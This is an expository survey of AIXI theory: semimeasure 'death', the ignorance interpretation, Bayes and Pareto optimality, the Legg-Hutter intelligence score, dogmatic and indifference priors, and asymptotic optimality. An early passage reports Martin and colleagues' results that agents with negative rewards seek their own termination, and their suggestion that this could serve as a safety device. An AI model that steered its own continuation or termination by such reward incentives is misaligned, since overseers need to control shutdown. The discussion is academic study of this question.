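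*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets a semimeasure as the distribution of a random sequence that may be finite or infinite, like the output of a machine that may halt. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply this interpretation to an agent. A policy maps histories that end in a percept to actions, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They call this death and interpret the semimeasure loss after an action as the probability that the action kills the agent.

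By their first theorem, death in this sense has the same value as moving to a state of zero reward for ever. The proof takes an environment whose percept probabilities can sum to less than 1 and converts it into one where they always sum to 1. It adds a "death percept" with a reward of 0, gives that percept the missing probability at every step, and makes it repeat for ever once it has appeared. Histories without the death percept keep their original probabilities and rewards, and those with it add nothing to a policy's value after death, because every later reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so a value-maximising agent behaves identically in them.

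The reward of zero for being dead follows from how the value adds up rewards, rather than from anyone's choice, and it stays fixed when the other rewards change. Suppose an agent knows that staying put earns 0.5 at every step and that jumping off a cliff kills it at once. If value is a weighted average of rewards, staying is worth 0.5 and jumping is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying worth −0.5 but leaves jumping at 0, so the agent jumps.

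Martin and colleagues prove two results about any agent that knows its environment and has an action that brings certain, immediate death. If rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value, the agent never takes the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it always takes a fatal action. In a proper probability measure, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower the value of every policy equally, so their ranking would not change. In a leaky environment, a policy that leads to an early death avoids part of the subtraction.

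This is why the function-minimising agent of the previous section needs its rewards rescaled. Its rewards ran from −4 to −1, so if one of its inputs ended the interaction, it would choose that input over guessing further. With rewards between 0 and 1, ending the interaction can never be better than continuing.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent designed to seek its own end would terminate itself once it was capable enough, perhaps before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to end itself.

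An agent that doesn't know its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of death, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 steps, the probability of that hypothesis has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.11, and the agent's estimate of its risk at the next step has fallen from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the real risk is still 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the actions it takes, even in a risky environment. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it has no evidence that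 the action is safe.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which death is likely but not certain. At every step the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of ½ of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its first reward with probability ½, its second with probability ¼, and its third with probability ⅛. Its value is

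$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

So the safe action is better, although the dangerous one gives twice the reward. Subtracting the same amount from both rewards can change this comparison, even if neither reward becomes negative. Subtracting ½ makes the two policies equally good, with a value of ½ each. Subtracting 1 gives the safe policy a value of 0 and the dangerous one a value of ⅓.

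Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. In AIXI's mixture it comes from programs that stop producing predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this happens more often when the agent is in danger. They propose to interpret it as ignorance instead, so that a semimeasure describes the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. If a semimeasure gives two percepts 0.5 and 0.3, the first percept's true probability could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

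An agent then needs a rule for choosing under a set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, which values each policy by its expected return under the worst distribution in the set. They compute this value with the Choquet integral, which generalises the ordinary average to non-additive probabilities. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst distribution puts all the missing probability on a future of zero rewards, so each policy gets the same value as on the death reading.

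The readings give different results in the two-action example because the lowest reward there is 1. The worst that can follow a missing prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter remark only that this raises the value of the dangerous policy above ⅔. Their formula gives 4/3, which makes the dangerous policy better than the safe one. Two other treatments each give a different answer.

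| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death: rewards received so far count, and nothing follows | 1 | ⅔ |
| Older definition: only histories that never end count | 1 | 0 |
| Ignorance: assume the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation: rescale so that nothing is missing | 1 | 2 |

The older definition, in Hutter's 2005 book, discards even the rewards that arrive before the interaction ends. Leike and Hutter replaced it because it also makes AIXI harder to approximate. Normalisation removes the danger of the interaction ending from the calculation.

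Under the pessimistic rule, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the agent's choices, because the value of the worst possible future shifts too. The rule also has the technical advantage that its values can be approximated from below when rewards are non-negative, whereas on the death reading this generally fails once rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify expecting the worst, and they leave open whether a well-founded normalisation would be better.

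### Is the average over all worlds the right yardstick?

AIXI has the highest expected reward on average over this class, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Genewein and colleagues object that this average may be the wrong measure for people who want AI systems that are useful in one particular world. If worlds like ours have 1 per cent of the weight, an agent that gets a reward of 0.9 in them and 0.5 everywhere else averages 0.504. An agent that gets 0.6 everywhere has a higher average, although anyone living in our world would prefer the first agent.

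Genewein and colleagues reply that narrowing the class requires strong assumptions, at least implicit ones, which can be harmful if they are wrong. A world with a prior weight of one in a million can overtake its rivals after about 20 bits of evidence, but no amount of evidence can raise the weight of a world that the designer has left out. The same applies to a suggestion they discuss for measuring intelligence by counting only tasks of "current and future human interest". Used as a strict filter, it would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees.

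They prefer a softer change that keeps every world in the class and adjusts the weights. One way is to choose a different reference machine, on which the worlds that matter have shorter programs. Another is to train a predictor on as much data from relevant sources as possible, so that the data determine the weights.

The reply is convincing about what an agent should believe, but the objection is about how to judge an agent. An agent can keep every computable world in its class and still be scored only on the tasks people care about. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. They add that AIXI must eventually overtake it as the tests become more general, provided that both have seen the same training data. This condition also weakens the objection, because an agent that has seen a lot of data from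 our world gives little weight to worlds that don't fit that data.

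## In what sense is the agent proved optimal?

Hutter wrote in 2003 that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He would call an agent universally optimal if it could learn any learnable task without built-in assumptions about its environment, and if no other program could learn significantly faster. He expected AIXI to meet this standard but had not proved it. He and others have proved several weaker results. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that some of these results depend heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine and that another holds for every policy.

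### The best average under its own prior

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in the mixture environment, which makes it Bayes-optimal. The only thing left to prove is that a highest value exists. Genewein and colleagues call Bayes-optimality "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". Other agents can earn more in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the same prior.

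Hutter suggested that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction, and cited as a precedent the traditional Bayesian solution for slot machines with unknown payout probabilities. That solution treats all payout probabilities as equally likely at the start and maximises the expected total reward. Many people regard the exact solution as optimal, although others defend different approaches. On this view, comparing AIXI with an agent that knows its world measures how much harder the task becomes when the world is unknown, not whether AIXI is optimal. In the earlier example with actions L and R, the difference was 0.4 units of reward.

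The weakness of this kind of optimality is that it is relative to the agent's own prior, so even an agent with an absurd prior is Bayes-optimal if it plans correctly.

### No policy does better everywhere

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that every Bayes-optimal policy has this property. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. If another policy did at least as well as the Bayes-optimal policy in every environment and better in at least one, its average would be higher, because every weight is positive. But the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest average, so no such policy exists.

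The L and R example shows how much this rules out. Action L always gives a reward of 0.5, and R gives 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The prior weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the lifetime is ten steps.

| Policy | Total in world A | Total in world B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L throughout | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| R once, then the better action | 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| R throughout | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

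If A and B are the only possible worlds, playing R throughout is not Pareto optimal, because trying R once does equally well in B and better in A. The other two policies are both Pareto optimal, because each does better than the other in one of the worlds. Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Even if an agent is Pareto optimal, another agent might do slightly worse in a few environments and much better in many others, and it would be reasonable to prefer that agent.

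Balanced Pareto optimality compares the gains and losses from switching policies, weighting each world's gain or loss by its prior weight. When any other policy replaces the Bayes-optimal one, the weighted gains never exceed the weighted losses. This is because the weighted losses minus the weighted gains equal the Bayes-optimal policy's average value minus the other policy's, and no policy has a higher average than the Bayes-optimal one. In the table, switching from the second policy to the first gains 0.5 in world A and loses 5 in world B, which gives a weighted gain of 0.4 and a weighted loss of 1.0.

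This still permits very uneven trades between individual environments. If the other policy does worse in only one environment, its gain in a second can be as large as that loss multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. AIXI's weights halve with each extra bit of complexity, so a policy that loses 0.0005 in one environment could gain about 0.5 in an environment ten bits more complex. Someone in the more complex environment would have good reason to prefer that policy.

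### The highest intelligence score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed to measure the intelligence of any agent by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward. Because total reward is capped at 1, the formula needs no discounting.

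"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" compares several agents informally. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. An agent that keeps a table of which rewards followed which observations and actions would score higher, because many environments contain regularities it would pick up. An agent that also plans two steps ahead would score higher still.

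The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, a complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted to reward agents for applying Ockham's razor, which they consider part of intelligence. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Ockham's razor as a basis for the definition.

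Legg and Hutter's other illustration is a game with twenty $10 notes. For each note, a questioner asks "Yes or no?" and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. They hold that yes is still the intelligent answer, because intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

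AIXI gets the highest score because of how the score is built. The score is a weighted average of a policy's values across environments, with weights that halve for each additional bit of complexity. This average is the policy's value in AIXI's mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that value. (Leike and Hutter make the match exact by using AIXI's full environment class and discounted rewards.) Legg and Hutter say this is no coincidence, since they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the AIXI equations. Having the highest score is therefore the same property as Bayes-optimality and balanced Pareto optimality, and is not independent evidence of AIXI's intelligence.

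Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the universal Turing machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

### Accurate predictions about the actions it takes

The remaining result is that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1 as it follows that policy, provided its class of environments includes the true one.

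The argument is similar to the one for Solomonoff's predictor, which can be badly wrong only a limited number of times. The actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators", don't affect the argument because the mixture takes them as given.

But the result covers only the actions that AIXI takes. An agent that always plays L learns to correctly predict a reward of 0.5 at every step, but it may still be completely wrong about R. Convergence would make AIXI act as well as an informed agent only if its predictions about untried actions improved too, and in many environments they don't.

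### A prior under which every policy is equally good

Leike and Hutter asked how much these results depend on the universal machine. They first constructed a machine under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps.

A new machine can be built from an ordinary universal machine for an agent with two actions, L and R. On the new machine, every program starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each step of the agent's life. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps L and R before passing the action to the rest of the program, and if it is 0, the machine passes the action unchanged. All combinations of the extra bits have the same weight, and no percept gives the agent any information about the next bit, so either action works like L half the time and like R half the time. The percepts therefore have the same distribution under every policy, and every policy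 has the same expected reward.

This prior, called the indifference prior, is universal because every environment in AIXI's class still has positive weight. AIXI's behaviour under it depends entirely on how AIXI breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so for a lifetime of a million steps its shortest program is more than a million bits long. It also works only for the lifetime it was built for, because if the agent lives longer, its actions after step $m$ matter again. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar difficulty on such a machine, because an error bound based on program length no longer guarantees fewer than $m$ errors.

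### A prior that enforces a chosen policy

Leike and Hutter's second construction, which they call the dogmatic prior, is more damaging. It can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad, by giving a high probability to an environment in which deviating from that policy brings a reward of 0 forever.

Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small number such as 0.1. The proof that AIXI will follow $\pi$ has four steps.

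1. **Build the punishing environment.** Call it $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the first action that differs, it pays 0 for ever. This environment is in AIXI's class, because a program can calculate what $\pi$ would do and approximate $\xi$ from below.

2. **Mix it into the prior.** The new mixture is
$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$
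Every environment that had positive weight in $\xi$ still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too. The total weight is below 1, which the definition allows.

3. **Follow the beliefs.** While the agent keeps to $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give every percept the same probability, so no percept can count against $\nu$. Its share of the weight stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the share of $\xi$ stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ these shares are about 0.909 and 0.091.

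4. **Compare the values.** If the agent keeps to $\pi$, both parts predict the same rewards, so the value is whatever $\xi$ expects $\pi$ to earn. If the agent leaves $\pi$, it gets 0 according to $\nu$ and at most 1 according to $\xi$. The average is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

So whenever the expected reward of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$, $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving $\pi$ has a value of at most 0.091, even if $\xi$ assigns probability 1 to getting the maximum reward at every step after leaving, so an agent whose policy earns 0.3 never tries anything else.

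For example, suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ guesses only every third bit correctly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ earns 1/3 per guess on average, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't get stuck following $\pi$, because when it expects $\pi$'s next guess to be wrong, it expects almost nothing from following $\pi$ and has little to lose by deviating. With slot machines, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling any lever whose expected reward is above zero.

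An agent with discounted rewards may eventually stop following $\pi$ if $\pi$'s expected value under $\xi$ falls too low, but a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$ can delay this until the remaining rewards carry little weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. There are only finitely many possible histories of 44 steps, and $\pi$ has positive expected value under $\xi$ after each of them, so one can choose $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for 44 steps, and the two policies' values differ by at most 0.01 in any environment. With a fixed lifetime, AIXI can be made to copy any policy, because a finite table of actions is always computable.

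### What the dogmatic prior does to the L and R example

Suppose the agent also considers a third world, in which L gives a reward of 0.5 as usual but using R once makes every reward 0 from then on. This world has a weight of 0.5, and the weights of A and B are halved to 0.4 and 0.1.

Playing L throughout still earns $0.5m$. If the agent tries R once, it gets nothing in the third world. In world A it loses one step and then returns to L, and in world B it continues with R. The expected total is

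$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.5\,(m-1) + 0.1\,m = 0.3m - 0.2$$

This is below $0.5m$ for every lifetime.

| Lifetime $m$ | L throughout | R once, without the third world | R once, with the third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 500.0 | 599.6 | 299.8 |

Any agent with more than four steps to live tries R if the third world is left out. Adding that world with weight 0.5 makes R look worse the longer the agent has to live, because there is more future reward to lose. If the weight is only 0.1, the agent tries R when it has more than nine steps left, but if the weight is one sixth or more, it never tries R.

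Experience doesn't help, because all three worlds give a reward of 0.5 for L. After a million steps the weights are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Even if the true world is B, the agent is both Bayes-optimal and Pareto optimal, and all its predictions about its own rewards are correct. Its caution would be justified in the third world, and nothing it observes can rule that world out.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

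The definition of Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, and AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever prior it uses. Leike and Hutter proved that this holds only because every policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments as large as AIXI's.

When A and B were the only worlds, playing R throughout was not Pareto optimal, because trying R once and then choosing the better action was at least as good in both. The two policies first differ after R has paid 0, when one continues with R and the other switches to L. Suppose we add a world in which the first use of R pays 0 and the second action determines every reward from then on, which is 1 per step if that action is R and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps in this world, playing R throughout earns 9 and the policy that switches earns 0. The switching policy is no longer at least as good in every world, so it no longer prevents playing R throughout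 from being Pareto optimal.

The general proof does the same for any pair of policies. If a rival does better in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. AIXI's class therefore contains a buddy environment against every rival. These environments need only finitely many hidden states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in some much smaller classes.

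### How AIXI can score near the minimum

AIXI's Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of universal Turing machine in both the agent's prior and the score's weights. AIXI gets the highest score if both use the same machine. Leike and Hutter showed what can happen if the machines differ.

The first case keeps the score fixed and changes the agent. An agent that minimises expected reward in the mixture that defines the score gets the lowest possible score. No computable policy reaches this minimum exactly, but one can come as close as desired by storing the minimiser's first actions in a table and doing anything afterwards. With the dogmatic prior for this computable policy, AIXI imitates it closely enough to score near the minimum too.

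We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the weights used to score it. Suppose AIXI's first action is L. We can then define an environment where starting with L gives a reward of 0 forever and starting with any other action gives a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and an ordinary universal mixture has the remaining 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999.

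The dogmatic prior can also raise a policy's score. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a universal machine on which it scores almost as high as any policy can. Legg and Hutter had listed "objective" among the properties of their measure, but Leike and Hutter concluded that it is entirely subjective.

In the game with the $10 notes, for example, suppose the machine has a very short program for a questioner who shoots at the thirteenth yes. Then "no" could have the higher expected reward, and a player who answered "no" would be rated as intelligent.

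### Why prediction is less sensitive to the machine

In passive prediction, the choice of machine matters much less. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the standard result. If $U$ and $V$ are universal machines, there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that their priors satisfy

$$c\,M_U(x) \le M_V(x) \le C\,M_U(x)$$

for every string $x$. The paper notes that researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant for this reason, and prove only theorems that hold for all of them.

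Suppose the true distribution has a complexity of 100 bits, and a predictor that knows it still makes 100,000 errors in a million predictions because the data are noisy. By Hutter's error bound, the universal predictor makes at most about 5,400 more. If the same distribution takes seven more bits on a different machine, the limit rises to about 5,600, which increases the maximum error rate by 0.02 percentage points.

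Leike and Hutter calculate that seven extra bits are also enough to make a program for an ordinary machine run on a dogmatic one with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Switching machines would hardly affect a predictor, but it could make an agent follow a bad policy for its whole life.

The difference comes from the data each receives. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a hypothesis that keeps making bad predictions keeps losing weight. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a false hypothesis about R can keep its weight indefinitely if it is also the reason the agent never tries R. Hutter's 2003 statement that AIXI "(slightly)" depends on the choice of machine correctly describes the program lengths, but a small change in those lengths can completely change what the agent does.

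### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that both are unnatural and suggest that their results can guide the search for a better one. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the machine's complexity, for instance the number of states and symbols in its table of rules. They reported that the ranking of their simple example agents did not depend much on which natural machine was used, but they had no general solution.

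Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by deriving a weight for each one, but he proved that his scheme gives no such weights. The scheme moves randomly between machines, and the probability of moving from one to another depends on how short a program the first needs to imitate the second. Each machine's weight would be its share of the visits in a stable long-run distribution, but no such distribution exists.

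Another option is to pick a reference machine and admit another machine only if each can imitate the other with a short program. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because imitating the reference machine then takes $m$ extra bits. It is less clear that it excludes every dogmatic prior. To imitate a dogmatic machine, the reference machine needs a program long enough to specify $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, but both can be simple, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. Leike and Hutter themselves object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

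Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives each machine a prior weight and proves that the resulting average is always identical to the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior, including a badly chosen one, is such an average for some choice of weights. A natural choice of machine would therefore require a principled choice of weights.

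### AIXI as a relative standard

Leike and Hutter write that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", but as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the universal machine. Once someone has chosen the machine, AIXI defines the best possible behaviour under the resulting prior, and one can compare practical agents with it. The theory gives no reason why two people who chose different machines should agree on which agent is better.

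This claim is weaker than Hutter's 2003 description of AIXI as parameter-free and unbiased. Genewein and colleagues qualify their statement of AIXI's optimality by referring to expected reward "under this prior".

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to too little exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies on its prior. If the prior discourages exploration, the agent never gets the data that would correct the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore looks for Bayesian agents that explore more and whose guarantees hold for any universal prior. The next section covers this work.

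### Can data outweigh the prior?

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory. Their proposal to train a predictor on as much relevant data as possible is also meant to address this.

Hutter had made a related argument in 2003. Error bounds that grow like $2^K$, such as the one for sequence prediction, are too large to be useful at the start of the agent's life. But if its early observations contain most of the information about the environment, in whatever form, the bound on later errors depends only on the remaining complexity. If three bits remain, the bound falls to about eight.

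Young's results limit how much a bad prior can harm prediction. His predictor updates its weights on a dataset of separate sequences, much as a language model learns from separate documents. The prior weight of the true source limits the predictor's total excess error compared with a predictor that knows how the data arose. If that weight is $2^{-1000}$, the excess is at most 1,000 bits however large the dataset is, which over a million sequences averages at most 0.001 bits each. A bad prior can make the total arbitrarily large, but it stays finite, so enough data always brings the average down.

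How much an agent learns from data depends on what the data show. In the L and R example, a million records of L leave the weights at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A single record of someone in the same world using R and receiving a 1 would identify the world as B, since only B allows that result.

Even such records don't help against the dogmatic prior in Leike and Hutter's proof. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture for every percept, including any records the agent reads. In that environment, other people use R safely but this agent cannot. The proof covers histories of any length, so the agent could read about a billion successful uses of R and still give the punishing environment the same weight. The records can change its behaviour only if they lead it to expect almost no reward from following $\pi$.

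So we cannot rely on data to correct a dogmatic prior. Genewein and colleagues' suggestion is more promising as a way to obtain the prior in the first place. If the agent's expectations come from a predictor trained on many cases in which agents left their usual policy and did well, nobody has to choose a machine by hand, and the data would not support a rule that singles out one agent for punishment. The predictor would still have to generalise from those agents to the new one, and where the data contain no examples of an action, its predictions would depend on the assumptions built into the training method.

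## Does the agent learn to act well in the long run?

AIXI has the best average performance over all computable worlds, but we can infer little from this about how well it does in the world it is actually in. Hutter showed with a very small example that no agent can learn to act as well, in every computable world, as an agent that knew its world from the start.

### Heaven and hell

The example has two worlds and two actions, 0 and 1. In world 0, an agent whose first action is 0 goes to "heaven" and receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. An agent whose first action is 1 goes to "hell" and receives 0 forever. In world 1, the two actions have the opposite effects. In both worlds, actions after the first do not affect the reward.

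Over $m$ steps, an agent that knows which world it is in earns $m$. If an agent doesn't know, then whichever action it picks, it earns nothing in one of the two worlds. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it earns only $m/2$ on average in each world.

Both worlds have very short programs, so no guarantee can limit an agent's losses by the complexity of its world. Solomonoff's error bound does this for prediction, where mistakes don't affect what comes next. In heaven and hell, the agent loses every later reward with its first mistake and can't use what the mistake teaches it.

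### When the Bayes mixture is self-optimising

One solution is to consider only classes of environments in which success is possible. A policy is self-optimising for a class if, as the lifetime grows, its average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. The heaven and hell example has no self-optimising policy. Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if a class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is also self-optimising, as long as the prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

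The L and R example shows how the proof works, with L paying 0.5 and R paying 0 in world A (weight 0.8) and 1 in world B (weight 0.2). The policy "try R once, then take the better action" loses 0.5 in world A and nothing in world B, compared with an agent that knows the world. Its average loss is therefore $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average loss of all, so its average loss is at most 0.4. World B contributes a fifth of its loss there to this average, so the loss in B can be at most $0.4/0.2 = 2$. This holds for every lifetime, so the loss per step is at most 0.02 over 100 steps and 0.002 over 1,000. In general,

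$$V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\xi}_{\nu} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\nu)} \sum_{\rho} w(\rho)\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\rho} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\rho}\bigr)$$

where $V^{\xi}_{\nu}$ is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy in environment $\nu$ and $\tilde\pi$ is any other policy. If the losses of $\tilde\pi$ per step go to zero in every environment, so do those of the Bayes-optimal policy.

The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the policy that succeeds in all of them acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates how likely each transition is, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. If the lifetime is a million steps, the random phase takes about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total, and the error in the estimates is also on the order of 1 per cent.

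With discounting, the result for ergodic processes requires an effective horizon that grows without limit with the agent's age. Discount weights of $1/k^2$ satisfy this, but geometric discounting does not. If the agent that plays L forever at $\gamma = 0.7$ had a growing horizon instead, it would eventually look far enough ahead for one test of R to be worthwhile.

### Judging the agent from where it stands

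AIXI's full class of environments contains heaven and hell, so no policy is self-optimising for that class. Hutter suggested a more lenient comparison for this class, which checks each decision against what an informed agent would do if it took over with the same history. An agent that has gone to hell then counts as having made only one wrong decision, because the informed agent couldn't get out either. Hutter thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. He claimed without proof that the fraction of AIXI's decisions that are wrong goes to zero in every problem "of relevance".

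Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turned this idea into exact definitions. They use the shortfall

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$$

which is the best value still attainable from the agent's current history, minus the value of the policy $\pi$ that the agent follows. There are three versions of asymptotic optimality, and each has to hold in every environment of the class:

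- **Strong:** the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the average of the shortfalls up to step $t$ goes to zero with probability 1. The agent may make serious mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.
- **In mean:** the expected shortfall at step $t$ goes to zero. Leike's thesis uses this version, which averages over all the histories the agent might have by then.

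Suppose L is the best action, and an agent plays L except that at step $t$ it starts a burst of ten Rs with probability $1/t$. At a late step it is very unlikely to be in a burst, so its expected shortfall goes to zero and it satisfies the version in mean. The bursts also take up a share of its time that goes to zero, so it satisfies the weak version. But the bursts never stop, with about seven starting between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 and about seven more by step 1,000,000,000. The agent's value drops by the same amount at the start of each one, so it does not satisfy the strong version.

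### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in work published in 2010 and 2013. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the 2010 result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and its key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example shows how this happens. Action L always gives a reward of 0.5. In world A, action R always gives 0. In world $D_n$, R gives 0 before step $n$ and 1 from step $n$ onwards. World A has prior weight ½ and each $D_n$ has weight $\frac{1}{2n(n+1)}$, so the weights add up to 1. The discount factor is 0.9. Trying R loses 0.05 in world A and gains at most 0.5 in any $D_n$, so it is worthwhile only if the worlds in which R improves have a combined probability above 1/11.

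Suppose the agent tries R at step 10 and gets 0. This rules out $D_1$ to $D_{10}$, and the remaining worlds $D_n$ have a combined probability of 1/12. The agent never tries R again, because L gives the same reward in every world, so playing it leaves the probability at 1/12. If the true world is $D_{1000}$, the agent gets 0.5 per step forever when it could have got 1.

Other prior weights for $D_n$, or a larger fixed discount factor, may delay the agent's last test, but the tests will still end. Because the weights have a finite sum, the total weight of the worlds in which R improves after step $t$ shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows, while world A keeps its weight. The agent's failure therefore doesn't depend on a perverse prior such as the dogmatic prior.

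### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

A different planning rule would not fix this. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof works as follows for the actions L and R and a discount factor of 0.9.

1. In world A, L pays 0.5 and R pays 0, so the value of a strongly optimal policy must approach 0.5. The next three steps carry 27 per cent of the total weight. Whenever the policy starts a run of three Rs, its value is therefore at most 0.36. This can happen only finitely often, so there is a step $T$ after which the policy never plays R three times in a row.
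2. Now take a world that is the same as A, except that three Rs in a row after step $T$ unlock a prize. The third R pays 1, and so does every later R.
3. The policy never unlocks the prize, so it receives the same percepts as in world A and its value stays at or below 0.5. Playing R from now on has a value of 0.81.

The shortfall therefore never falls below 0.31. For other discount functions the proof gives a shortfall of at least ¼.

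The proof needs a definite step $T$ after which the runs of R stop. A policy that chooses at random may have no such step, because its runs of R can become rarer and rarer but never stop occurring.

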